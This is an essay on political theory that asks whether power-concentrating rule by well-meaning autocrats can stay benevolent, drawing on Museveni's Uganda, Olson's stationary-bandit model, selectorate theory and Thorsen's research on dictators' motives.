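# Why governments concentrate power to keep it, and whether benevolent rule can last

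## The argument and its terms

Political theorists have long asked whether government by one person or a few can stay good for a long time if the rulers mean well. Some argue that it cannot, because a government must keep power before it can do anything else, governments usually keep power by concentrating control in a few people, and good intentions are a weak guarantee of how those people will act over decades. A serious counterargument is that a well-meaning ruler who does not fear losing power can plan further ahead than a politician who faces an election next year.

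Both sides can cite the career of Yoweri Museveni, the president of Uganda. His rebel army took the capital, Kampala, in January 1986 after five years of guerrilla war. At his swearing-in, he told the crowd that democracy was their right and that government "should not be the master, but the servant of the people". He said Africans had watched one group throw out another and then turn out worse, and he asked the crowd not to count his movement among such groups. Daily Monitor's *MUSEVENI 24 YEARS LATER* prints the text of the speech. He is better remembered for saying that year that Africa's problem was "not the people but leaders who want to overstay in power". Newspapers often place that line in the swearing-in speech, as Daily Monitor's *Ruling for long is good* does, but the printed text does not contain it. Capital FM (2026) traces it to a collection of writing from 1986.

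Museveni was to govern for four years and then hand over to civilian rule, a Daily Monitor columnist recalled. The 1995 constitution allowed a president two terms and barred candidates over 75, according to Index on Censorship (2026). Parliament scrapped the term limit in 2005. It dropped the age limit in 2017, after a brawl in which members threw chairs, according to Class FM's *He once criticised African leaders who cling to power*. Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026 with 71.65% of the vote by the electoral commission's count, according to Oelofse (2026) in *Uganda's election ends with another term for Museveni*. The government had shut off the internet for the vote, and Michigan Public (2026) carried reports of deadly violence and widespread intimidation. His term runs to 2031. He spoke as president at an 80th birthday party in Kalungu District on 4 December 2026, according to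 New Vision's *Museveni urges Kalungu residents to shun sectarianism, focus on wealth creation* (2026). His son, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, commands the armed forces and said in November that he will run for president, according to Ncube (2026) in *Uganda Army Chief Vows to Run for President*.

Museveni's forty years in power have brought Ugandans mixed results. DW's *Uganda at a crossroads as Museveni begins new term* (2026) puts the country's output at $3.9 billion in 1986 and $53.9 billion in 2024. The population more than tripled over that period, so output per person rose about fourfold, not adjusted for inflation. Many Ugandans credit him with peace after the killings of the 1970s and early 1980s. His government also won praise for its fight against AIDS, but Reuters' *Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni seeks seventh term after four decades in power* (2026) describes corruption that badly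 weakened public services, and cites a UNICEF figure that only one in four children who enter primary school reaches secondary school.

In 2012 Museveni told an audience in Kenya that "the more you stay, the more you learn", and in November 2025, in remarks that Pulse Uganda (2025) quoted, he argued that people who share a leader's principles ought to beg him not to go. His account differs from two other possible readings, that he never meant what he said in 1986 or that he meant it and changed. It may be self-serving, but a sincere ruler would also reason this way if he thought his programme depended on him, and nobody else can tell whether Museveni is sincere or self-serving.

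### The terms

A *ruler* is the person or small group, elected or not, with the final say over a government. A *regime* is the set of rules and the group from which rulers come, and it can outlive any one ruler. If Kainerugaba took over from his father with the same party and generals supporting him, Uganda would have a new ruler but the same regime.

An *autocracy* is a regime in which voters cannot remove the ruler through free and fair elections, and a "dictator" or "autocrat" is the ruler of such a regime. A country can hold elections and still be an autocracy. Uganda votes every five years, but Chatham House's *Uganda election* (2026) notes that supporters of the main challenger, the musician Bobi Wine, reported abductions, arbitrary detention and violence by the security forces during the last campaign, while another leading opponent, Kizza Besigye, was in prison on treason charges.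 On that evidence, Uganda is an autocracy.

*Concentrated control* means that one person or a few people decide on appointments, force and money, and nobody else can block them. A party, an army or a royal family can hold such control collectively. When the ruler holds it personally, political scientists call it *personalist rule*. Uganda is hard to classify. Chatham House describes a ruling party that uses the state to suppress other centres of power, which sounds like party control. But it also describes a president who has drawn his family closer to the centre of power as his capacity to decide alone reportedly declines.

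Even a personalist ruler depends on a *winning coalition*, the people whose support a ruler must have to stay in office. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) takes the term from selectorate theory, an account of how rulers buy support. The coalition is roughly half the voters in a fair contest between two candidates, but it might be only a few dozen officers under a military dictator.

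A *constraint* is a limit on a ruler that someone else has both the power and the motive to enforce. Uganda adopted a presidential term limit in 1995. Parliament had the power to defend it, but voted to remove it before it had ever stopped a president from standing. The elected village committees that Museveni described in his 1986 speech came close to meeting this definition. Nobody could join the army or the police without their clearance, and they were to be "watchdogs for the population". But they watched local chiefs, hospital staff and soldiers and reported to Museveni, and nothing in his description gave them power over him.

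*Entrenchment* is any change that makes a ruler or regime harder to remove, and the votes of 2005 and 2017 are clear examples. A *commitment problem* is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the person who makes it will later be free to break it. The promise to leave after four years had this problem from the start, because the man who made it would command the army when the time came to leave. Honest rulers have the same problem, because listeners cannot tell them from dishonest ones.

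The last term, *benevolence*, means caring about the welfare of the governed for its own sake, and not only as a means of staying in power. This definition concerns motives, whereas writers on economic development often judge by results. Easterly's *Benevolent Autocrats*, for example, uses that phrase for leaders in non-democratic countries who receive credit for high growth. Motives and results don't always match, since a selfish ruler may preside over a boom and a kind one over a famine.

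### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A government must hold power to pursue any aim.
2. So when keeping power conflicts with another aim, the other aim gives way.
3. Concentrated control is the usual means of keeping power.
4. Good intentions do not reliably survive such conflicts, long tenure or a change of ruler.

Conclusion: benevolence is not a durable stabiliser.

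None of this requires rulers to be selfish. A ruler who wants to build schools needs to hold office just as much as one who wants to steal from the treasury. Some claims are stronger. The publisher's description of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *The dictator's handbook* sums up the book's starting point as "leaders do whatever keeps them in power", regardless of the national interest. Their 2008 model assumes, more carefully, that leaders want first to gain and keep power and, once they have secured it, to control as much government revenue as they can. Mayhew (2012) also puts power first in *Congress*, a classic study of American legislators, treating them as "single-minded seekers of reelection". The 2008 model and *Congress* both present this ordering as a starting assumption, not as a finding about politicians' motives. The assumption is useful if it predicts what politicians do.

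The word "so" in the second premise marks an inference that does not strictly follow from the first. If power is worth having only as a means, then a ruler who could stay in power only by wrecking the schools has no reason to stay for the schools' sake. The inference is plausible because rulers rarely face that conflict all at once. They choose between this year's school budget and this year's army pay, and giving up one school budget seems a small loss compared with losing every future one. A ruler can sincerely reason this way each year and never build the schools.

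The third premise is about what rulers do, and it leaves open whether doing so works for them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders keep their jobs, on average, only about half as long as autocratic ones. This average does not show whether gathering control lengthens a ruler's time in office or whether rulers who were already secure find control easier to gather.

The fourth combines three ways good intentions can fail. A ruler may keep them but be unable to act on them, may lose them after years in office, or may die and be succeeded by someone who never had them. Each requires different evidence, but any one of them would be enough for the argument over a long enough period.

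### The rival view

The case for the secure, well-meaning ruler starts with how long he expects to rule. Many of the things that help a country most, such as roads, schools and courts that investors trust, cost money now and bring returns later. A ruler who expects to be gone in two years bears the cost and misses the return. The best-known version of this argument is in Olson (1993), *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, which compares rulers to bandits. Roving bandits steal everything and move on, so nobody bothers to produce. A "stationary bandit" who settles down and takes a regular share as taxes wants there to be something to tax next year, so he has a reason to provide order and other public goods.

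Olson's reasoning also shows why a ruler's security in office matters so much. An autocrat gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield over his expected time in office. If a farm is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax, ignoring interest, a ruler who expects ten more years in office would collect 50 by taxing it and 100 by seizing it, so he seizes it. An equally greedy ruler who expects thirty more years would collect 150 in tax, so he lets the farmer keep it.

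A secure ruler may also have good motives. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor*, an economics textbook, lists benevolence among the common motives of people who lead governments, along with nepotism, ideology and self-interest. Such a ruler can plan for the long term and is free to carry out those plans. He need not buy off a faction that would block a land reform, or drop a vaccination programme because it will not show results before the next election. Experience also accumulates, as Museveni says. On this view, concentrated control lets a good ruler do good, and the constraints that would stop a bad ruler mostly get in the way. Even if it is true that other aims give way to power, this may do little harm, because a secure ruler seldom has to choose between them.

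That is a strong case, and its strongest part does not depend on benevolence. Olson's autocrat behaves well out of self-interest, but only if he expects a long future, which an old ruler with no settled heir does not have. In the abstract of *Dictadura, democracia y desarrollo* (1994), a Spanish version of the article, Olson gives the uncertainty of succession as one reason why autocracies rarely perform well economically for more than a generation. To show that good rule can last longer, the rival view has to assume that the ruler cares what happens after he is gone, which the fourth premise puts in doubt.

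### Two meanings of "stabiliser"

The two sides can also misunderstand each other, because "benevolence is a stabiliser" can mean that good rule keeps a regime in place, or that good intentions keep power well used. Either can happen without the other. Olson's bandit might govern well enough to stay in office for life without caring about anyone, while a conscientious president might use power well and still be removed in a coup.

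CORE Econ's model of a dictator is a simple version of the claim that good rule keeps a regime in place. Basic public services cost $5 million a year, and the dictator keeps any tax he collects beyond that. Even if he keeps nothing, he has a 10% risk of removal each year for reasons unrelated to his performance, which gives him an expected ten years in office. Heavier taxes provoke revolt, so he must give up $10.5 million in annual revenue for each extra year he hopes to last. A purely self-interested dictator does best by collecting $57.5 million a year, which gives him an expected five years in office and a total of $262.5 million for himself. A ruler who wanted nothing for himself would collect only the $5 million and could expect ten years.

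Good rule protects the ruler in this model because the danger comes from overtaxed citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model also includes rivals within the regime. A challenger brings down the ruler by winning over a single member of the winning coalition, so a ruler who spent on clinics what those members expected for themselves would give one of them a reason to defect. Whether good rule protects a ruler therefore depends a good deal on who can remove him.

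The four premises are mainly about whether good intentions keep a government using its power well. They don't settle whether governing well, whatever the motive, helps a regime last, a question that needs separate evidence.

The answer matters especially to people concerned with the very long term. They worry about lock-in, a state of the world in which some values or rulers stay in control for an extremely long time, and some of them wonder whether it would be tolerable if the rulers were good. Small risks add up over such periods. Suppose each successor to a good ruler has a 90% chance of being equally good, and a regime never recovers from a bad ruler. The chance that every ruler has been good is then about 35% after ten handovers and about 0.5% after fifty. In practice, countries have sometimes recovered when bad rulers died or fell and better ones followed. A regime that nobody could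 remove might prevent such a recovery.

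## Is staying in power a government's first aim?

The claim that governments put survival first can mean three things. It can mean that rulers want power more than anything else. It can mean that they need power to get anything else, so even a selfless ruler would guard it. Or it can describe who remains in office, because rulers who neglect their own survival lose power to people who don't, whatever either of them wanted. The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished wanting power from needing it more than a century ago in *Politics as a Vocation*. He wrote that people in politics seek power "as a means in serving other aims, ideal or egoistic", or else for its own sake, to enjoy the prestige it gives.

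The prospects for benevolent rule depend on which meaning is right. If all rulers want power above everything, the welfare of the governed can only come second. If they merely need power, a ruler can be sincerely benevolent and still do some of what a selfish one would do. If selection favors rulers who put power first, benevolent people may often take power but seldom keep it.

### Whose survival?

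A regime can outlive its ruler, and a state can outlive its regime. *When Dictators Die*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, found that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to a change of regime, because the system he built usually stays in place. The people who run that system can therefore want it to last without caring much whether he does. Members of a democratic party can likewise put the party's hold on power ahead of its leader's. Britain's Conservative MPs dropped Margaret Thatcher as leader in 1990, and the party won the next election under John Major.

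These interests can conflict. A military ruler who fears civil war may end his own regime to hold the country together. A ruler who refuses to end a losing war may gain a few more months in office but lose the state. Most evidence on motives concerns the person in charge, so a finding that rulers cling to office does not show that they would work as hard to protect the regime or the state.

### Why an altruist would hold on to office

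In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) justify their focus on staying in office by arguing that holding power is "a minimal requirement to achieve any other political end". In their model, a leader who stays in office receives a fixed benefit plus any revenue she has not spent on her supporters, and a leader who loses office receives zero. This is a strong assumption, because it means that she does not care at all how her successor governs, whereas an altruist would care a great deal.

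Suppose a ruler cares only about the people he governs. He believes another term of his rule would be worth 100 to them, and a term under his likely successor would be worth 40. He has to decide whether to tolerate or repress an opposition movement. Tolerating it is worth 10 to the people straight away, because they can speak and organise freely, but it leaves him only a 60% chance of keeping office. Repressing it adds nothing for them but raises his chance to 90%.

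| | Successor worth 40 | Successor worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | 10 + (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 40) = 86 | 10 + (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 80) = 102 |
| Repress | (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 40) = 94 | (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 80) = 98 |

Against the weaker successor the altruist represses, and he does it for the people's sake. Against the better one he tolerates the opposition and accepts the risk. More generally, let *V* be the value of his own rule, *S* the value of his successor's, and *B* the immediate benefit of tolerance. Let *p* be his chance of staying if he represses and *q* his chance if he doesn't. He represses when

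(*p* − *q*) × (*V* − *S*) > *B*.

With these numbers, he represses whenever he rates the successor below about 67.

The formula has no term for his enjoyment of office. If he thought his successor would govern as well as he does, *V* − *S* would be zero and he would have no reason to repress, however much safer repression made him. But if he thought his rivals worthless, he would repress unless tolerance was worth more than 30 to the people, and he would look much like a ruler who simply loved power.

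The weak point is that *V* and *S* are the ruler's own estimates, and under concentrated control nobody can overrule them. Suppose the successor would be worth 80 but the ruler believes 40. He represses, and the people can expect 98 instead of 102. Repression also makes the mistake harder to discover, since opponents who cannot publish, organise or run a city have no chance to show how they would govern. Voters may be wrong too, but in a fair election their estimates, rather than the ruler's, decide whether he stays in power.

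Few rulers are as selfless as this one, and many have reason to fear what happens after they leave. Suppose he faces the successor worth 80, but counts the personal danger of losing office as a further loss of 20. Tolerance now comes to 94 and repression to 96, so he represses a rival he would otherwise have tolerated, even though he cares about the people as much as before.

Thorsen (2020), in *Only In It for Power and Wealth?*, a dissertation on dictators' motives, makes the same distinction. She argues that threats change a ruler's priorities but not his basic aims. After surviving a coup attempt in 2002, Hugo Chávez kept to his socialist programme in Venezuela, but he also centralised power and spent more on his own security. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola promised to step down, then changed his mind at about the time that neighbouring Zambia stripped its former president of immunity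 and began legal proceedings against him. The timing suggests fear of prosecution but doesn't prove it. A political opponent of Robert Mugabe thought that he stayed in power in Zimbabwe for a similar reason, because of the mass killings in Matabeleland early in his rule. Repression makes leaving office more dangerous, so a ruler who represses once for the public good may then have a private reason to do it again.

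Selfish rulers face the same choice. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a leader who wants only to hold office and fears a revolution either suppresses freedoms that help opponents organise, such as free assembly, or expands them to placate the public. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. The altruist and the office-seeker would often act alike, so to tell them apart a researcher needs to find behaviour on which they would differ.

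### What dictators seem to want

Thorsen tried to do this. She drew 20 names at random from a database of dictators who held power at some point between the Second World War and 2008, leaving out anyone who had ruled for less than six months. She wrote a case study of each, using more than ten sources on average, and looked for six kinds of behaviour that would make little sense for someone who wanted only power or money:

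- harming a group that clearly belongs to his winning coalition;
- helping a group that clearly does not;
- relying on a larger coalition than he needs;
- stepping down voluntarily, without a large payment;
- living on a low or moderate income, without stealing;
- using far more violence than staying in power requires.

The violence test applies only to rulers whose ideology excludes some group from society. For that test and the three about coalitions, the behaviour also has to fit the ruler's professed ideology.

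The presence of one of these signs is stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose a researcher is initially 30% confident that a dictator is ideologically motivated, and that a given sign appears in half of ideological dictators but in only 5% of selfish ones. Finding the sign should raise her confidence to about 81%, while not finding it should lower her confidence only to about 18%, because many ideological dictators never show it. Thorsen used this kind of calculation, known as Bayesian updating, alongside her own overall judgement of each man.

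Thorsen judged 12 of the 20 dictators (60%) to be mainly ideological, six (30%) to be mainly self-interested and two (10%) to be mixed. The mainly self-interested included Sani Abacha of Nigeria, Fulgencio Batista of Cuba and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, who all stole enormous sums. Park Chung-hee of South Korea had great personal power for his last ten years and did not enrich himself. Because the sample is small, the true share of mainly ideological dictators could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, even if all of Thorsen's judgements are correct.

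Her larger study used 695 obituaries in Western newspapers to code the motives of 297 dead dictators. She rated 25% as very ideologically motivated and 44% as relatively so. For 43% of the dictators, at least one obituary stated outright that he had ideological aims or cared about his people. For 16%, an obituary stated that he was after power, wealth or his own advantage. Motives also seemed stable, as Thorsen found no substantial change in 89% of the dictators while they were in office, and only 5% became notably more selfish.

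Obituaries are useful here because foreign correspondents who knew the country often wrote them, and because they cover obscure rulers as well as famous ones. But they are thin evidence of a ruler's motives. Writers may go easy on the dead. A short obituary can easily miss a slow change of character, and Thorsen accepts that her figures probably understate such changes. Stolen money may come to light only after the obituary is published, which matters most for the rulers who died in office, a little under a third of the total. A dictator whose policies succeeded may also seem better-intentioned than one whose policies failed.

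Thorsen checked for several of these problems. She compared the obituary ratings of 15 dictators with her detailed case studies and found that the obituary ratings did not generally lean towards idealism. But she had made both sets of ratings herself, so the comparison was not independent. An assistant who recoded 50 of the dictators largely agreed with her but rated some of them as more selfish. Thorsen thinks most of those differences arose because the assistant treated ruthlessness as selfishness. Russian and Brazilian obituaries of a handful of rulers made them look slightly more ideological than Western ones did, which does not support the suspicion that Western newspapers flattered them.

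The 44% is the least certain figure, because that category includes men whose behaviour fits either motive and others about whom little is known. The 25% is more reliable, since Thorsen required very good evidence for her top rating. Even that lower figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that all rulers want power more than anything else.

Thorsen counts any sincerely held idea of a good society as ideology, including ideas that exclude or target whole groups, so the 25% figure is not the share of dictators who were benevolent. Pol Pot, under whom about a quarter of Cambodians died, is in her top category. She expects ideological dictators to guard their power too, because they need it to carry out their plans, so the figure also doesn't show that these men would have given up power for their ideals.

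### Doctrine at a cost to power

A stricter test is whether rulers ever pursue an aim that they could see might lose them office. Thorsen argues that the desire for power cannot explain the murder of the Jews under Adolf Hitler. The victims were no threat to his rule, and killing them did little to frighten everyone else, since many Germans did not know what was happening in the camps. She considers the policy highly imprudent for anyone trying to maximise power, and thinks only sincere belief explains it. By contrast, she thinks Joseph Stalin was driven mainly by power, although ideology may have played a part in policies such as the forced collectivisation of farms.

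Mao Zedong is a harder case because, as Thorsen points out, he lived modestly and followed his doctrine through the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to industrialise China at speed, and later the Cultural Revolution. The Great Leap is the better evidence that power was not his first aim, because the famine it caused weakened his standing in the party. The Cultural Revolution strengthened his position by bringing down Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and other leaders who had gained authority after the famine. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take a different view of Mao in a Harvard talk transcribed in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022). They said that he and Deng Xiaoping both chose policies that kept them in power, but that Mao's impoverished the country while Deng's later let the economy grow.

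The two accounts of Mao are easy to reconcile. Mao and Hitler both carried out their worst policies after they had secured control, when they had power to waste on doctrine. Neither knowingly gave up office for his beliefs, though Hitler risked his regime and the German state on a war and lost both. Thorsen grants that a lust for power might also explain the conquests.

Josip Tito of Yugoslavia seems to have taken a more deliberate risk when he refused to take orders from Stalin. The Soviet bloc responded with an economic blockade, and the Soviets sponsored an attempt to assassinate him. Thorsen treats this as a case of Tito putting conviction above safety. But obedience may not have been safe either. Over the next few years, several communist leaders were hanged in neighbouring countries that stayed under Soviet control. Tito ruled until he died in 1980.

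Two less famous rulers fit the description better. Abdul Rahman al-Iryani, the president of North Yemen from 1967, had spent 15 years in prison for opposing the country's religious monarchy. Tribal leaders backed by Saudi Arabia held much of the power in the new republic and largely controlled the army. Al-Iryani nonetheless forced out a conservative prime minister and appointed a left-wing reformer who had no power base of his own. Marcello Caetano, who governed Portugal from 1968, insisted on keeping its African colonies after many of his own supporters had turned against the policy. Both men lost power in 1974. Caetano may have misjudged the danger. Thorsen's tests assume that dictators are roughly right about what keeps them in office, so such a mistake could look like principle. But he had been just as stubborn in private before he took over, when he risked the succession by writing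 critical letters to his predecessor, António de Oliveira Salazar.

### Officers who hand power back

Some military rulers appear not to want office for long. Amadou Touré overthrew the dictator of Mali in 1991. He brought in a democratic constitution with a limit of two presidential terms, stayed out of the election and handed power to the winner in 1992. Alejandro Lanusse of Argentina and João Figueiredo of Brazil also ended military regimes with elections in which they did not stand. According to Thorsen, Lanusse had passed up several earlier chances to take power. None of the three seems to have made money from office.

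Love of power is a poor explanation for what these men did, but their choices were not all equally free. Thorsen counts four of her 20 dictators as having stepped down voluntarily, and Touré is the only one of the three officers among them. Figueiredo governed during an economic crisis that narrowed his options. University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) reports research that found that career pressure, not ideology, leads officers to protect or overthrow dictators. The finding concerns officers in general more than the few who end up ruling, but it could help to explain the exits. An officer whose ambitions lie within the army may have little wish to be president. Lanusse and Figueiredo gave up their office and their regimes, but the army survived as an institution.

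A ruler who leaves office can stay in politics, and he gives up less by leaving if he thinks he could return to power. *Why We Elect Former Dictators and Their Children* (2026) finds that former dictators or their children have won the top office in about a fifth of new democracies since the mid-1970s. One of them, Touré, won Mali's presidency in 2002.

Estimates of how often rulers leave freely vary widely. Among Thorsen's 297 dictators, 7% left completely voluntarily and another 22% partly so, for example by accepting an election defeat they might have resisted by force. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith described a student who studied hundreds of leaders, apparently in democracies, and found only four who left without obvious pressure. One of the four took a senior European post and another became head of a very large company. Much of the gap comes from definitions. The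 student counted a leader as pushed out if he was likely to lose the next election, whereas Thorsen asked whether a dictator could have stayed longer without serious danger to himself.

By either count, few rulers leave power freely. They might stay because they love power, because they think they need it, or because they are afraid to leave, so the rarity of free exits is weak evidence about their motives. The minority who do leave freely are more informative, because they show that not every ruler wants to stay.

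### Who is left in office

Al-Iryani and Caetano took risks with their support and lost office. When rulers like them are removed, more cautious ones remain, and this selection can make rulers as a group look devoted to survival even if few of them are. Suppose half of all new rulers are careful about keeping power and face a 5% risk of removal each year, while the other half are careless and face a 20% risk. The careful ones last 20 years on average and the careless ones five. If both kinds keep taking office in equal numbers, about four-fifths of the rulers in office at any time will be careful, compared with half of new rulers.

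This effect distorts Thorsen's figures less than it would a survey of sitting dictators, because she counted each ruler once, however long he lasted. Her findings are therefore better evidence about the people who become dictators than about the people who govern most of the time. However, her six-month minimum still excludes the rulers who lost power fastest.

Selection may also begin before rulers take office, when it could favour believers. Thorsen argues that someone who only wants to be rich can go into business, while years as a guerrilla or in a banned opposition make sense mainly for a person with a cause. Her evidence is mixed. Among the 20 dictators, imprisonment before taking power correlated moderately (0.41) with ideological motivation, but only five had been imprisoned. A broader five-point scale of how hard each man's route to power had been showed no strong correlation with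 ideological motivation.

Selection removes rulers whose support falls below the level they need to stay in power. Rulers well above that level can use the surplus for many purposes, as the contrast between Mao and Deng suggests, so not every act has to serve survival. Chance also plays a part, since a careless ruler can last for decades if the opposition is divided.

Of the three meanings, the claim that all rulers want power most is the one to give up. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do not rely on it. They told the Harvard audience that leaders may care about policy but cannot carry it out if they lose their jobs. The claim that rulers need power still holds, and selection strengthens it, because rulers who forget this need tend to lose power.

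But the need for power supports a weaker claim than the argument's second premise, that other aims give way whenever they conflict with keeping power. An altruist sacrifices his other aims only when he thinks his successor would be bad enough to justify the harm of keeping power. He might let a good rival win. However, the people he governs have to rely on his opinion of the rival, and a ruler who has devoted his life to a cause may not think highly of anyone who opposes it.

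## How the need to stay in power bends policy

Even an unselfish ruler has to keep the support of the people who could remove him. How he can spend the government's money depends partly on how many of them there are and what they want. He may also have to avoid policies that would help the country but strengthen his rivals. Political scientists and economists have modelled both pressures, mostly with selfish rulers in mind. Their models help show how far a ruler can pursue other aims.

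### Paying supporters

The best-known model of what rulers owe their supporters is selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published as an article in 2002 and as a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, in 2003. The *selectorate* (of size *S*) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, which means the voters in a democracy and might mean party members in a one-party state. The *winning coalition* (of size *W*) is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A country with rigged elections can have a huge selectorate and a tiny winning coalition, because everyone votes but only a few officers and officials could bring the ruler down.

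The ruler can buy support with private goods, such as monopolies and chances to take bribes, which go only to people he chooses. He can also buy it with public goods, such as national defence and honest courts, which benefit everyone. He keeps any money he doesn't need to spend.

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 1,000,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth 50 to every person in the country. If he needs 100 supporters, he could instead give each of them 10,000, which they would much prefer. If he needs a million, each would get only 1, so they would rather have the public good. Supporters prefer the public good once he needs more than 20,000 of them, because each share of the money is then less than 50. He buys what his supporters value most, so with a large enough coalition everyone else benefits too, even if he cares about no one.

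Most policies mix private and public benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues borrow an example from the political scientist Robert Bates, who studied farm policy in Africa. Many governments made farmers sell their crops to a state board, usually for less than the world price, and then kept production up with cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A better price would have helped every farmer, but a government could direct the subsidies to its supporters.

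The ratio *W*/*S* affects how much a ruler must spend to keep his supporters loyal. A challenger can offer them the whole budget this year, but he can't credibly promise to keep them on afterwards, because once in office he will want the people he trusts most. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is *W*/*S*.

If supporters in the coalition of 100 again value each year's income at 80% of the previous year's, all future years together are worth four times the present one. A loyal supporter who receives *g* a year therefore has the equivalent of 5*g*. A defector gets 10,000 at once and then a chance of the usual pay, worth 10,000 + 4 × (*W*/*S*) × *g* in total. With a selectorate of 200, the chance is one half, and the ruler must pay each supporter about 3,333 a year to prevent defection. With a selectorate of 10,000, the chance is 1% and about 2,016 is enough.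 The ruler then spends about 202,000 on his supporters and has nearly 800,000 left.

A ruler can pay patient supporters less, because they worry more about losing their future pay. If supporters valued each year's income only half as much as the previous year's, the ruler with the selectorate of 10,000 would have to pay them about 5,000 each.

In the Harvard talk that Growth Lab transcribed, Bueno de Mesquita used Leopold II to argue that institutions matter more than character. As king of the Belgians, Leopold depended on a fairly broad coalition and promoted laws protecting women and banning child labour. In the Congo, which he ruled as his own property, he depended on a small force under European officers. He grew rich there from ivory and rubber while millions of people died. The comparison is useful because it involves the same man, but Leopold never visited the Congo and may not have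 cared about the people there. Bueno de Mesquita answered those who blame racism by saying that Mobutu later governed the country in the same way, but this reply loses the advantage of the original comparison because it brings in a different ruler.

### Who the supporters are

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated coalition size on a five-point scale, using existing ratings of how open and competitive each country's politics were. They found that countries with larger coalitions tended to have higher incomes, better public health and less corruption.

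Hanson and Gallagher (2012) argue in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* that using such ratings for autocracies takes "a leap of faith". Even specialists in a single autocracy struggle to say who could remove its ruler. China changed its economic policy dramatically after 1978, as did Vietnam after 1986, but Hanson and Gallagher found no evidence linking these changes to the measured size of either group. They think each coalition's members and their interests changed instead. North Korea's rulers relied on relatives, party officials and the army, while South Korea's relied on an alliance with private industry, which was arguably no larger but had more to gain from growth.

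Hanson and Gallagher also object that selectorate theory treats political freedom as a public good that rulers supply along with schools and clinics. But several East Asian governments supplied schools and roads while suppressing their opponents. In a later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Hanson and Gallagher call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

The theory's supporters have some answers. A reviewer for the Independent Institute judged that the book's statistical work held up well overall, but suspected that the book sometimes fitted explanations to events after the fact. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita said that coalition size had no significant effect on the growth rate, but that growth varied much more under small coalitions. If so, South Korea's boom is consistent with the theory, but coalition size can't be used to predict whether a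 country will turn out like South Korea or North Korea.

Paying a hundred supporters is still cheaper than paying a million, but Hanson and Gallagher add that supporters don't all want the same thing. A general may want a bigger army budget, while an exporter may want a port and workers who can read. A ruler who gives the exporter what he wants will also help many other people.

### The stationary bandit's tax rate

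Olson started from the ruler's own income. He had read about a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it is wrong. Olson agreed that such a ruler has a reason to maintain his property. But the ruler also has a reason to collect as much revenue as he can, and he taxes everything, including people's work.

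Suppose people work less as taxes rise, so that a country's output is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate. Revenue is then 100*t*(1 − *t*). A tax of 40% raises 24, a tax of 50% raises 25 and a tax of 60% raises 24. A secure and selfish ruler therefore sets the tax at 50%, which gives him 25 and leaves his subjects 25. They would be richer without the tax, but they are still better off than under roving bandits.

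The same ruler will pay for some public goods. At a tax rate of 50%, he receives half of any extra output, so he keeps spending until his last dollar adds two dollars to output. He will build a road that costs 10 and adds 30 to output. A benevolent ruler would also build a road that costs 10 and adds 15, but this ruler won't, because it would bring him only 7.5.

In 1996, Olson and Martin McGuire extended the model to ruling groups that also earn income in the ordinary economy. High taxes reduce that income, so such a group wants lower ones. In the example above, a group that earned 40% of the country's after-tax income would do best with a tax of about 17%, and a group that earned half or more would do best to take no tax for itself. Olson calls such a large stake an *encompassing interest*, and he thinks a democratic majority usually has a larger one than an autocrat.

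All this assumes the ruler expects to stay long enough to collect the taxes. A ruler worried about surviving the next year gains by seizing property, as in the earlier example of the farm, and by defaulting on his debts or printing money. Even one who expects to stay for decades has trouble persuading people to invest, because no judge can hold him to a promise and everyone knows that a coup or an illness could end his rule early. Olson thinks this gave subjects good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and that it's why a hereditary heir could be useful even if he had no talent for governing.

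In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita said that governments with small coalitions provide some public goods because they need people to be productive enough to bring in revenue. If oil or minerals replace that revenue, the ruler loses less by neglecting schools.

In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen is not fully convinced by Olson's stationary bandit. He objects that much of the argument treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who were not. Olson did allow for expensive tastes, and thought that autocrats' pursuit of military power and prestige cost their subjects more than palaces did. But an autocrat who only wants money for his army still has a reason to protect the harvest, whereas Mao's Great Leap Forward destroyed part of the output he could have taxed.

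### Rulers who owned the economy

Greedy rulers are a harder problem for Olson's model because it should fit them best. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001) describes rulers who owned much of their countries' economies and still governed badly. Rafael Trujillo eventually controlled about 85% of the Dominican economy. By Olson's reasoning, he should have wanted it to be as productive as possible, but Robinson reports that neither rapid development nor efficient public investment followed. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy, and income per person grew by only 0.8% a year under their rule. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos had interests in practically every industry. Income per person there was slightly higher than South Korea's when he took office in 1965, but only about a third of South Korea's when he fell in 1986.

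Robinson argues that a long time horizon did not lead rulers to promote growth either. The Duvaliers, father and son, ruled Haiti almost unchallenged from 1957 into the 1980s while its economy stagnated. The rulers who presided over rapid growth in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had far smaller personal holdings than Trujillo.

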